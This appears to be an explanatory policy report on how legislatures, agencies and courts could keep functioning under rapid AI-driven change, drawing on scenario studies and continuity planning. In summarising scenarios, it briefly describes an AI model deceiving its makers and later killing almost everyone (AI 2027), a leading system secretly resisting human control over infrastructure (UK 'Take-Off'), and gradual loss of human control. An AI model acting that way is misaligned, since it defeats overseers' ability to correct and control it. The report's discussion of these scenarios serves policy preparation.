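# Keeping government institutions working through rapid AI-driven upheaval

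## What does it take for a government to keep working, and what could AI change?

A government's institutional resilience is the ability of its legislature, courts and public agencies to keep doing their jobs when conditions change quickly. States have long prepared for upheavals such as war, epidemics and the sudden loss of leaders. Artificial intelligence (AI) could bring a less familiar kind. If machines can do much of the work people do with documents, code and conversation, they could change who holds money, what officials and citizens can know, and how much work public offices have to handle. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly much faster. Researchers use scenario studies to try to estimate how badly it would strain the state.

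A legislature, such as the US Congress or the UK Parliament, makes laws and decides how the state raises and spends money. Public agencies apply those laws to particular people and firms, for example by collecting taxes, paying pensions, licensing doctors and inspecting factories. Courts settle disputes about what the law requires, including cases where a citizen says the state has broken it.

Legislatures, agencies and courts depend on one another to get a job done. To create a new disability benefit, for example, the legislature passes a statute that defines who qualifies and a budget that supplies the money. An agency then writes the detailed rules, hires assessors and decides claims. A claimant whom the agency turns down can go to court, and a judge may order the agency to decide again. The agency needs the statute for its authority to pay anyone and the budget to hire assessors. The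 judge can't pay the claimant and relies on the agency to obey the order. The legislature doesn't process claims, so its law has no effect unless the agency applies it and the courts hold the agency to it.

Courts have the least power in this arrangement. In *Federalist 78* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton pointed out that the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and depend on the executive to carry out their judgments. His account of separate branches fits the United States better than Britain, where ministers sit in Parliament and normally command a majority there, but British judges also need officials to act on their rulings.

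### A four-part test of functioning

An institution is functioning when its decisions are made in time, follow the law, are carried out, and can be corrected. In established democracies, all four conditions rarely fail at once, but partial failure is common, and there are recent examples of each condition failing.

The US Congress had passed no budget for much of the government when the financial year began on 1 October 2025, and it did not restore funding until 12 November. Congress was late, but its members kept all their powers during those 43 days, their votes were valid, and agencies obeyed the result by suspending work they had no money to do.

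Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used automation to bill welfare recipients quickly but unlawfully. From 2015, officials compared the earnings recipients had reported with annual tax records, spread the annual figure evenly over the year, and billed people for the apparent overpayment. Automation let them raise debts against more than 400,000 people, far more than staff could have checked by hand. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for debts based on averaging alone.

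In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) the US Supreme Court gave a lawful and final ruling that states could not segregate public schools by race. But as Hamilton had pointed out, courts depend on the executive to enforce their judgments. Ten years later almost all Black children in the states of the former Confederacy still attended segregated schools, because local officials resisted and the federal government seldom forced them to comply.

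Correction failed in the British Post Office cases. From about 2000, courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, the people who run local post offices, of theft or false accounting based on figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. Verdicts came promptly and sentences took effect. Defendants could appeal, but the Post Office, which had brought most of the prosecutions, did not disclose what it knew about the faults, so they had little evidence to support an appeal. The Court of Appeal quashed the first large group of convictions in 2021, and Parliament cleared most of the rest by statute in 2024.

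A formal right of appeal is a poor guide to whether anyone can correct a mistake. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, sets a stricter standard, under which evidence of an error has to reach a body with the power to demand a response and put the correction into effect, and a workable alternative has to exist by then. Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026), in *Managing the AI Future*, adds that correction depends on conditions that a crisis can remove, such as working connections, usable records and channels through which citizens can complain. Her main case is the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, where a digital payroll serves more than 800,000 people and where 809 drone and missile attacks struck between February and April 2026. She asks whether, if the regional government added AI to that payroll, officials could still question, pause or override it when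 records were incomplete and a strike had cut the network. This is a thought experiment in a policy commentary, and few governments work under drone fire, but a flood or a cyberattack could also take down the records that an appeal needs.

The four parts also compete for the same staff and hours. Every appeal delays a final answer, so an agency that abolished appeals would report shorter waiting times. Robodebt would have done very well on that measure. Judging a government's performance under strain by speed alone tends to reward the cuts to legality and correction that do the most harm later.

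### State capacity and legitimacy

Political scientists use the term state capacity for a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, through staff, money, information and authority. The term has long been used loosely. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman (2021) narrowed it to the functions scholars most commonly expect of a modern state: protecting the country from outside threats, keeping order within it, providing the administration and basic infrastructure an economy needs, and raising revenue. They distinguished three kinds of capacity behind these functions. Extractive capacity is the ability to tax, coercive capacity is the ability to use force or credibly threaten it, and administrative capacity covers the competence of officials, the keeping of records and the reach of offices across the territory.

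Hanson and Sigman then estimated a yearly score for each country in a standard data set of political regimes from 1960 to 2015, using a statistical method that infers an unseen quantity from many visible indicators. The three capabilities were closely related, possibly because a tax office needs accurate records, trustworthy staff and some power to enforce the law, while police and record-keepers need tax revenue. Damage to one capability will therefore probably spread to the others. The scores cannot show how quickly it would spread within a country, and they end well before the current wave of AI.

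Capacity is separate from the choice to use it, so a government that decides not to inspect restaurants differs from one that has no inspectors. Capacity also doesn't ensure that a government acts lawfully or answers to anyone, since even a police state can have plenty of it. In the four-part test, capacity mostly affects whether officials decide in time and carry out their decisions, and it matters much less for legality and correction.

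Legitimacy covers some of what remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of the word. The sociologist Max Weber used it descriptively: a government is legitimate if people believe in its authority, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the legality of its rules. Most philosophers use it to ask whether the authority is justified, whatever people believe. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber that belief alone is not enough, and that power is legitimate when people can justify it by their own standards. For the philosopher Bernard Williams, a state must first provide security and the conditions for cooperation, and then be able to justify how it provides them.

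Both senses of legitimacy matter for institutions under strain. Courts have no force of their own and depend largely on legitimacy in Weber's sense, since most losing parties comply without being forced. People's belief in an institution's legitimacy can last for a while after its conduct worsens, and it can also collapse when the institution doesn't deserve it. On Williams's view, a government that stops delivering loses its claim to legitimacy even if its procedures are correct, and delivering by any means available does not earn that claim. Tran warns against any single index in which technical capability could make up for missing public accountability. A regulator may have wide legal powers and strong public support but too few qualified staff to use those powers, and a score that averaged all three would hide the shortage.

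### What AI can do in late 2026

The strongest AI models can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, if a computer can check the answer. This is an updated estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose tests grade each task by how long it takes people (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). Models do less well where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) tried six models, including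 the two leaders, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Even so, AI is very widely used. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, although a person with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). In a Gallup poll in the second quarter of 2026, 52% of US workers said they used AI in their jobs, and 15% said they used it daily (Semafor, *More US employees are using AI, poll finds*, 2026).

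### Three shifts

AI could disrupt the work of government by changing economic power, information flows or administrative capacity. All three have started to change in 2026, though by very different amounts.

Economic power depends on who earns, who pays tax and who can bargain with the state. Governments that want AI in their services mostly rent the computing from a few large firms, which affects their bargaining position. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and Amazon advised its customers to move their work out of its Middle East region, as Aqrawi-Whitcomb recounts. A ministry that receives such advice has to follow it or accept the risk. Tran writes that when an essential service changes cloud provider, staff may have to rewrite applications, transfer large data sets, replace the systems that check users' identities, and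 retrain. A state can have full legal authority over a service and still have no practical way to leave its supplier. AI could also weaken the state by moving income from workers to the owners of machines, because governments draw much of their revenue from wages, which are now the easiest income to tax.

Information flows determine what officials and citizens can know and trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published in November 2026, shows how those flows can be limited. Anthropic, a leading AI company, gave METR's assessors unusual access so that they could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The assessors could freely publish their broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers. METR disclosed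 the redactions and listed what was missing as far as it could. Officials who read the assessment must still take its central judgment largely on trust, although how much AI speeds up research may determine how long governments have to prepare.

Citizens are also changing where they get information. OpenAI product lead Adam Fry said that ChatGPT gets about 20% as many search-like questions as Google, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes an interview with the newsletter Big Technology. The figure is OpenAI's own and includes every question that triggers a web search. Even if the true share were half that, many people would learn about a new tax rule or a polling place from an AI-written answer that no public body has seen.

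One of the shifts is in administrative capacity, meaning how much work officials can do and how much the people and firms who deal with them can do. The share of US employees who say their organisation has adopted AI rose from 41% to 47% in a single quarter of 2026, according to Gallup figures reported by Semafor. Those who use it do so mostly for writing, editing and research. Benefit claims, planning objections and court filings all require writing and research, and some agencies already receive AI-written claims and complaints in numbers that strain their staff. Officials' replies take writing too, so AI can help both sides. But officials must also judge whether a claimant is telling the truth and how an unclear rule applies, and models are weakest at such judgments, according to METR's and Epoch's results. If that pattern holds, AI will reduce the work of making a request sooner than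 the work of deciding it properly. Gallup surveyed employees in general, so its figures cannot show whether government offices are adopting AI faster or slower than the people who write to them.

### Sudden and creeping crises

The damage from any of these shifts will depend partly on whether anyone recognises it as an emergency. Crisis researchers usually call a situation a crisis when leaders see a threat to a society's core values or life-sustaining systems that they must deal with urgently and under deep uncertainty. A sudden crisis has an obvious beginning and usually an end. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) gives the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the standard examples.

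A creeping crisis builds gradually, with no single moment at which everyone agrees that an emergency has begun. Boin and colleagues stress that the threat and the attention people pay to it both develop over time and can diverge widely. AIDS killed many Americans in the early 1980s, but the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. COVID-19 spread visibly from country to country and still surprised politicians and hospital managers. Officials may even make matters worse by dealing with one symptom effectively, because attention can then fade while the cause keeps growing. Afterwards, officials find it hard to say that nobody could have seen the crisis coming, and Boin and colleagues expect public trust in institutions to decline slowly as such cases add up.

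The paper is conceptual, and its main examples are threats that did become serious. It doesn't show how many slow-building problems fade on their own, so a government can't use it to decide which ones to treat as emergencies. It does give some reason for optimism, since anyone who notices a creeping crisis has time to act.

AI could cause either sudden or gradual disruption. If a payments system lost the cloud region it depends on, every minister would know within hours. A slow fall in payroll tax income, or a backlog that grows by a few per cent each month, would be less obvious, and officials could deal with each month's shortfall or extra work through overtime and a temporary fix. Both kinds of disruption can also happen at once, as they did with COVID-19. An agency that has spent two years absorbing extra claims may have no spare staff when its systems fail.

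## How fast and how severely do scenario studies expect government to be strained?

A scenario is a detailed story about one way the future could go, which planners use to find where their plans would fail. Unlike a forecast, it doesn't give a probability or date that events can prove wrong. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written by the UK government's scientific advisers for ministries, describes five scenarios. The advisers declined to say how likely each one is, and they ask officials to test every policy against all five. It is useful for a department to learn that its benefits system would fail in two of the scenarios, even if neither happens.

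Some well-known studies mix the two forms. *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, tells a single story almost month by month, and its dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a specific story is worth working through even when it is unlikely. For example, a story with ten independent steps, each 80% probable, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full. So a government should not plan for the exact events of *AI 2027*, though it might plan for the kind of pressure the scenario describes.

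### Change within a few years

The studies that expect the fastest change base their scenarios on AI that does AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that such AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. In March 2025, they thought it fairly likely that AI would match human researchers within ten or twenty years.

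Their argument rests on growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, so AI labour grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, total research effort will grow at a rate closer to AI's than to humans'.

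Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because ideas get harder to find as a field matures and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take at least a 600-fold rise in research effort. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even their conservative projection for the decade after AI matches human researchers is a ten-million-fold rise.

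People and official calendars would not speed up with technology. If technology moved ten times faster, a two-year term of the US House of Representatives would cover twenty years' worth of change, and each annual budget would cover ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours at that speed. They don't rank institutions, but their argument implies that those with fixed timetables, especially legislatures, would fall behind first. They want governments to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI, and settle how to share power before the acceleration begins, since the powerful will have less reason to agree afterwards.

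The forecast averages progress across fields, which makes it less useful for planning a public service. The paper's response to the objection that experiments are slow is that progress could be explosive in mathematics, computing and simulation even if medicine stood still. That may well be true of the average, but a drug regulator would then see little change while the officials who defend government networks saw a great deal. Neither could tell from a general warning about "a century in a decade" what to prepare for.

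*AI 2027* describes AI research accelerating inside one fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own programming early in 2027 and then most of its research, with each model helping to build the next. China steals one of the models. The White House, worried about losing the race, draws closer to the company and keeps what it knows secret. Congress and the public learn how serious the situation is only in October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks evidence that the newest model may be deceiving its makers. A small committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to carry on. In one ending the committee carries on, and AI systems later kill almost everyone. In the other it slows down and regains control, and a handful of people end up with enormous power.

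In both of the scenario's endings, legislative oversight fails first because Congress lacks information, even though no laws change and no buildings are destroyed. The scenario made no recommendations, but in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's nonprofit, published a proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group would do this by slowing research, forcing AI companies to disclose more, and spreading power over more companies and countries.

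### Slow change, with two very different outcomes

Studies that expect slow change disagree sharply about how severely government will be strained. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They expect researchers to invent a method, firms to build products on it, individuals to start using the products, and organisations to rearrange their work around them, which takes longest. Factory owners gained little from electric power for almost forty years after the first power stations, because they had to rebuild their factories around it. In high-stakes work the delay is partly deliberate, because tools can perform worse in use than in testing. An American company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds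 of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen existing problems such as inequality, a weak press and the concentration of power, but they do not name an institution that would fail first. They recommend building resilience through technical expertise inside government, reporting of AI failures, and many independent defences. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved developers, partly because that would create single points of failure.

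Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also assume gradual change, and think it could end in the permanent loss of human control over society. They give no dates. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and clerks who use judgement when they apply a rule. In their scenario, competition pushes firms and states to replace people with cheaper and faster AI. The state comes to depend less on its citizens, including for revenue, and so has less reason to listen to them. Companies that profit from the change use their money to influence law and public opinion, which speeds up the change.

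By the four-part test, such a government would look healthy for a long time. It would decide quickly, follow its own rules and carry out its decisions. In the scenario, crime and petty corruption even fall at first. Correction would fail because, although elections would continue, citizens and politicians would lose the ability to understand or change what the AI systems did.

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure the problem, for instance by tracking AI's share of national income and the complexity of legislation. They also propose limits on what AI may decide or own, taxes on AI revenue, and faster and more representative democratic procedures. They say limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps, because countries that accept them may fall behind countries that don't. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

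The argument's mechanism is clear, but there is little direct evidence for it, since no state has yet run without human labour. It also depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role. If doctors, judges and carers stayed human, society would keep much of its leverage. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a computer simulation to estimate the timing. In the simulation, human capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with common safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions. These numbers come from one author's equations, not from data on any real institution, so they aren't a reliable basis for planning. Sahoo also proposes protected budgets for prevention that can't be diverted to a crisis elsewhere, and this proposal doesn't depend on the dates.

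### The same AI, with different results for government

The UK scenarios are useful here because they vary other factors besides the speed of AI. The scientific advisers chose five contrasting combinations of scores, from 1 to 5, on six uncertainties: AI capability, how widely firms and countries share access to it, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. They wrote one story for each combination and left out any response by the UK government so that officials could test their own responses.

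In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows after 2028, and public opposition and legal limits hold back adoption. In "Open Frontier", progress also slows, but cheap AI that anyone can download spreads widely and criminals use it heavily. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost every intellectual task from 2029, and the leading system secretly resists human control while running critical infrastructure.

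The most informative comparison is between "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", because AI capability scores 3 in both but the strain on government differs greatly. In "Augmented Growth", a shortage of computing power, the law and social custom keep humans involved in most tasks, job losses score 2, and public services improve. In "Transformation Economy", two American companies dominate, job losses score 4, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. AI makes expert drafting and advice available to everyone, and the lower friction overwhelms institutions. Income tax receipts fall as welfare spending rises. The advisers assumed this difference in strain when they wrote the stories, so it isn't evidence about what will happen, but it is a reason not to assume that government will get into trouble as soon as some AI breakthrough occurs.

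Other official and think-tank scenario studies cover much the same range. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) has four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion.

### The studies compared

Several of the studies describe a mechanism without saying which institution it would hit first, so the fourth column is partly inference.

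| Study | Assumed speed | Path to strain | What gives way first | Advice to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of progress in under a decade, once AI matches human researchers | AI takes over research; technology outruns human decisions | Bodies with fixed timetables, especially legislatures | Spread chips and data centres among democracies; ease official use of AI; agree early on sharing power |
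| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence around the end of 2027 | A company automates its own research, in secret and in a race with China | Oversight by Congress | None in the scenario; its authors later proposed a delay to 2040 |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual, with no dates | Competition replaces workers and officials; the state needs citizens less | Citizens' power to correct the state | Measure human influence; limit AI's authority; speed up democratic procedures |
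| *AI as Normal Technology* | Decades | Organisations adapt slowly; AI worsens existing problems | No single institution | Build resilience and expertise; report failures; avoid concentrating AI |
| Government Office for Science | Five stories to 2030; the two most disruptive turn in 2029 | Varies; in "Transformation Economy", cheap expertise and mass job loss | Institutions that handle requests, then public finances | No policies; methods for testing them |

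### Does slow adoption protect institutions?

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will bring change slowly, that is good news for government. An agency that adopts AI over twenty years can run trials, fix faults, retrain its staff and wait for the courts to settle what the law allows. Robodebt shows the harm that automating quickly can do. Slow adoption also gives workers time to change jobs and finance ministries time to change taxes.

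*AI as Normal Technology* mostly considers the risks to whoever adopts AI, but government also has to deal with everyone else's adoption. A benefits office may need a procurement contract, a privacy review and a union agreement before it uses a chatbot, while a claimant needs only a phone. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a related point in his 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that professionals were already using general chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve them.

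An invented example shows why the gap between the two speeds matters. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims a week and decides 1,000. Claimants' use of AI then raises the number of claims by 2% a month, while the agency's use of AI raises the number of decisions by 1% a month. After a year the agency has about 3,800 undecided claims, more than three weeks' work, and the backlog is growing faster every month. If the two rates were equal, there would be no backlog, whatever the rate.

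Events in 2026 have supplied evidence for both slow and fast change. Few workers in Gallup's poll used AI daily and no model passed Hong's trial, so most organisations still can't hand whole jobs to AI, and the mass unemployment described in "Transformation Economy" has not arrived. But the same models are good enough to write the claims and complaints that already strain some agencies. Individuals also took up the tools quickly. According to GO-Science, weekly users of ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million by late 2025.

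Slow adoption therefore seems to give labour markets and tax systems more time to adjust, but leave the offices that handle public requests with less. Agencies still needn't adopt AI as fast as the public does. An office can start using AI to sort its post quickly and wait longer before letting it refuse pensions, because a wrong refusal does far more harm than a sorting error. Waiting also carries a risk even if AI progress stalls. "Slow Burn", by Government Office for Science staff, notes that a pause could leave institutions unready for a later breakthrough. During a few quiet years, a finance ministry is likely to cut the team preparing for one.

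### Disagreement about timing

AI forecasters have changed their timelines a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts moved from around 2070 in his 2018 forecast to about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 later that year, and 2027 by the end of 2022. His estimates then moved later again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he brought forward his median for a nearer milestone, the "automated coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for programming. Lifland moved his date by a similar amount.

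By the summer of 2026, the *AI 2027* team had graded its scenario and judged that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed it described. The worst miss was the forecast that the public would rank AI much higher among its concerns. The survey the team had chosen showed no such rise. China also had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario. If that pattern continued, governments would face technology close to the scenario's with much less of the political urgency that makes its leaders act.

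Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much AI already speeds up work at AI companies. METR measured a coding speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times but thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff, asked in April 2026, estimated about four times, and Kokotajlo assumed two. Even within the AI Futures Project, one forecaster gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, leaving a 20% chance that it takes more than eight years. All of these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slows development would make them wrong without showing that they were unreasonable.

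The two camps are closer than their titles make them seem. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Narayanan, Kapoor and a colleague agreed that AI would behave as a normal technology for some time, but that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not, if companies built and deployed it this decade. They still disagree about whether that will happen and how soon a laboratory breakthrough would reach everyone else. An automated coder would be a milestone for an AI company, but its effects might take a month or fifteen years to reach a housing office.

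### What to do without knowing the speed

Several measures look sensible in every scenario. Even "Slow Burn", the mildest, contains frequent AI-enabled cyberattacks and forged accounts of major events, so usable records, trained staff and a manual way to pay pensions would help there too. So would hiring people who understand AI, requiring companies to report serious failures, and being able to move staff to an office whose workload suddenly doubles. *AI as Normal Technology* and the AI Futures Project have very different views of the future, but both call for more disclosure. But spare staff look like waste in a quiet year, and a manual process decays if nobody uses it.

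Other measures are worthwhile only if change is fast. Delaying superintelligence to 2040 achieves little if nobody would have built it by then anyway, and the restrictions needed could hold back useful AI in the meantime and strengthen the few firms allowed to continue. Rules for claiming resources in space, which MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start on early, can wait if progress is slow. Broad emergency powers do more harm than good in the slow scenarios, because they would remain in law for years, available to a leader who wanted to use AI to seize power.

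A government can postpone some of these costs by deciding now what it will do if certain things happen. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes controls for public bodies that are meant to stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Each body would watch what AI can do, sort its own uses by the harm a mistake could cause, and write "if-then" rules under which a new capability or a run of incidents automatically leads to tighter access, an independent review or a suspension. Officials would revisit the rules every three or six months. Xavier built the framework from existing reports and research and has not tested it.

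The hard part is finding a trigger that officials can observe themselves. If the warning sign is how fast AI is improving inside a company, they depend on that company for the information, and METR's assessment of Anthropic showed how much of the evidence assessors see can fail to reach the public. An agency has better access to data on its own work. It can count how many claims arrive each week, how long each one is, and how many decisions it loses on appeal, and it can set in advance the level at which it will move extra staff to handle claims. Those numbers would rise late in a scenario like *AI 2027*, where the decisive events happen in secret, but they would be among the first to change in "Transformation Economy".

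## What do existing continuity plans provide, and which AI shocks do they miss?

Governments have long planned what officials will do in an emergency. Continuity of government plans are meant to preserve lawful leadership and the constitutional order through a catastrophe. Continuity of operations plans are meant to let a single agency keep performing its essential functions, which are the tasks it must keep up, or resume within a set time, whatever happens. The United States publishes unusually detailed rules on both, so most of what follows concerns American plans.

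### From bunkers to dispersed offices

In the 1950s American planners prepared for a Soviet nuclear attack on Washington. They built shelters outside the city, such as Mount Weather in Virginia, and by the early 1960s a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia. Such a plan works only if leaders have time to travel, which stopped being a reasonable assumption once missiles could arrive in half an hour, rather than the hours bombers would have taken.

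The attacks of 11 September 2001 came without usable warning. The Secret Service hurried Vice President Dick Cheney into a bunker under the White House, while President George W. Bush spent much of the day on Air Force One with unreliable communications. Members of Congress left the Capitol without clear instructions on where to go. For months afterwards, the administration rotated about a hundred senior officials through secret sites outside Washington.

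George W. Bush signed a new national continuity policy in 2007. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which writes the detailed rules, was still following it in *Continuity Guidance Circular 2* (2013). Barack Obama replaced it in 2016 with Presidential Policy Directive 40 (PPD-40), which told FEMA to issue binding directives to the executive branch and to assess each department's plans every two years. These directives don't bind Congress or the courts. In its *Continuity Planning Framework for the Federal Executive Branch* (2023), FEMA followed a 2020 strategy and asked departments to stop relying on advance warning and to routinely spread staff, data and equipment across the country, so that work can resume before anyone has to move.

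The national policy behind FEMA's directives then changed again. On 19 January 2025, his last full day as president, Joe Biden signed a memorandum titled National Continuity Policy and revoked most of a 2020 order on the same subject through the White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025). Two months later, in the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), Donald Trump ordered a review of all continuity policies within 180 days. The list of policies to review includes Biden's memorandum but omits PPD-40, so the memorandum had very probably replaced PPD-40, which FEMA's directives of 2023 and 2024 cite as their authority. Trump also asked for changes to the whole scheme of essential functions, which he called overlapping and overbroad.

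The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, names no new continuity directive, but it rejects the "all-hazards" approach behind FEMA's planning. It calls for realistic risk assessments in place of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". It mentions AI only as a technology to build and adopt.

The all-hazards approach is worth keeping for AI shocks. Planners who use it prepare for the effect of a disruption, whatever its cause, so an agency with a plan for losing a database doesn't have to guess whether a flood or a faulty AI agent will destroy it. By contrast, a register that ranks risks by realistic likelihood will tend to give little weight to something that has never happened. But the White House has a point that existing policies suit isolated emergencies better than disruption of a whole system, which AI could cause.

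FEMA's own capacity is also in doubt. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that FEMA had cut staff without weighing the consequences and had no strategic workforce plan (reported in Newhouse 2026, *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*). The finding was about disaster response, but the office that writes the continuity directives and checks other departments' plans is also part of FEMA.

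### How a continuity plan works

Continuity planners start by ranking an agency's work. Federal agencies use three tiers. The first is the eight national essential functions, such as defending the country and maintaining a stable economy. The second is agency tasks that must run continuously because a national function depends on them, and the third is other core tasks that an agency cannot put off. A hypothetical pensions agency would probably put monthly payments in the second tier and new applications in the third, and stop publishing statistics during a disruption.

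FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2018), which the agency updated in 2024 for states, cities and private organisations, advises planners to rank tasks by how soon they must resume, what else fails if they don't, and what the leadership prefers. The ranking can change with circumstances. For example, clearing snow from roads is essential only in winter.

Planners then set a maximum tolerable downtime for each function, the longest it can stop before the agency fails in its mission. They work out which staff, equipment, data and buildings the function needs and look for any single loss that would stop it. If payments can stop for two days, a backup computer that takes a week to start is no use. Whatever limits an agency sets, FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024) calls for emergency staff to be performing essential functions within 12 hours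 of a plan's activation, and to be able to continue for up to 30 days or until normal work resumes.

An order of succession prepares for missing leaders by listing, in sequence, at least three positions whose holders can take over a leadership post. It names positions rather than individuals because people change jobs. Where possible, the most important departments must include someone who works far from the head of the organisation. The order must comply with the Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, which limits who may temporarily fill a post that needs Senate confirmation, and for how long.

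Taking over a post doesn't settle which legal powers the successor can use, so agencies also write delegations of authority. A delegation might let the head of the pensions agency's regional office approve payments and sign emergency contracts. It must state the limits of these powers, the events that start and end them, and whether the holder may pass them on.

A leader then puts the plan into force (an active trigger) or, if nobody can reach the leaders, staff act because conditions set in advance have occurred (a passive trigger). Staff may move to an alternate site, work from home, or devolve the work, which means transferring legal authority and responsibility to staff at a distant office. Those staff must train for the role every year. Devolution can be partial, and it can take effect almost at once because nobody travels. A city might devolve some functions to the county, but FEMA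 warns that laws, licensing and liability can prevent this.

Reconstitution is the return to normal operations or the move to a new way of operating. A manager, preferably one with no other emergency role, assesses the damage to staff, buildings and records, and brings functions back in order of priority. Authority returns from the devolution site, and the agency reviews what went wrong. People who depend on low-priority functions have to wait for them to resume. But FEMA treats legally required protections, such as equal access for disabled people, as essential even during a disruption.

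### Keeping the records abroad

Estonia has taken the idea of an alternate site further than most countries. It keeps many of its official records only in digital form, suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, and borders Russia. In 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to open a "data embassy", a set of Estonian government servers in a Luxembourg state data centre. The servers hold copies of ten critical databases, including the population, land and business registers. The international law that protects embassies does not clearly cover a server room, so the two governments wrote a treaty that gives the room similar protection. Luxembourg's officials can't enter it without Estonia's permission.

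Ukraine had to do something similar in a hurry. Its law had required important government data to stay on servers inside the country. On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament changed the law so that state bodies could use commercial cloud services. Officials and engineers then copied registers to data centres abroad while Russia was attacking, partly on suitcase-sized storage devices. Amazon and Microsoft provided much of the service for free. Ministries kept running and many digital services stayed available, which is strong evidence that moving records can keep a state working during a war. But the records were still vulnerable to cyberattacks, and one in December 2024 forced the justice ministry to take its registers offline. Restoring them all took weeks.

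Both countries were protecting their records from physical destruction and occupation. A continuously updated backup does not protect against an AI system's mistakes, because it copies each wrong entry. To undo a month of bad decisions, an agency needs dated copies from before the month began and a log of what the system changed. Estonia's arrangement requires more legal work than renting space from a cloud company, but it leaves fewer decisions to a foreign firm.

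### Emergency clauses in state constitutions

Ukraine's parliament could still meet and change the law. American planners in the Cold War worried that a legislature might be unable to do so, and the federal government circulated a model clause for state constitutions. In the law journal article *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, Frazier (2024) counts versions of the clause in 35 states and asks what they would allow if AI caused the emergency.

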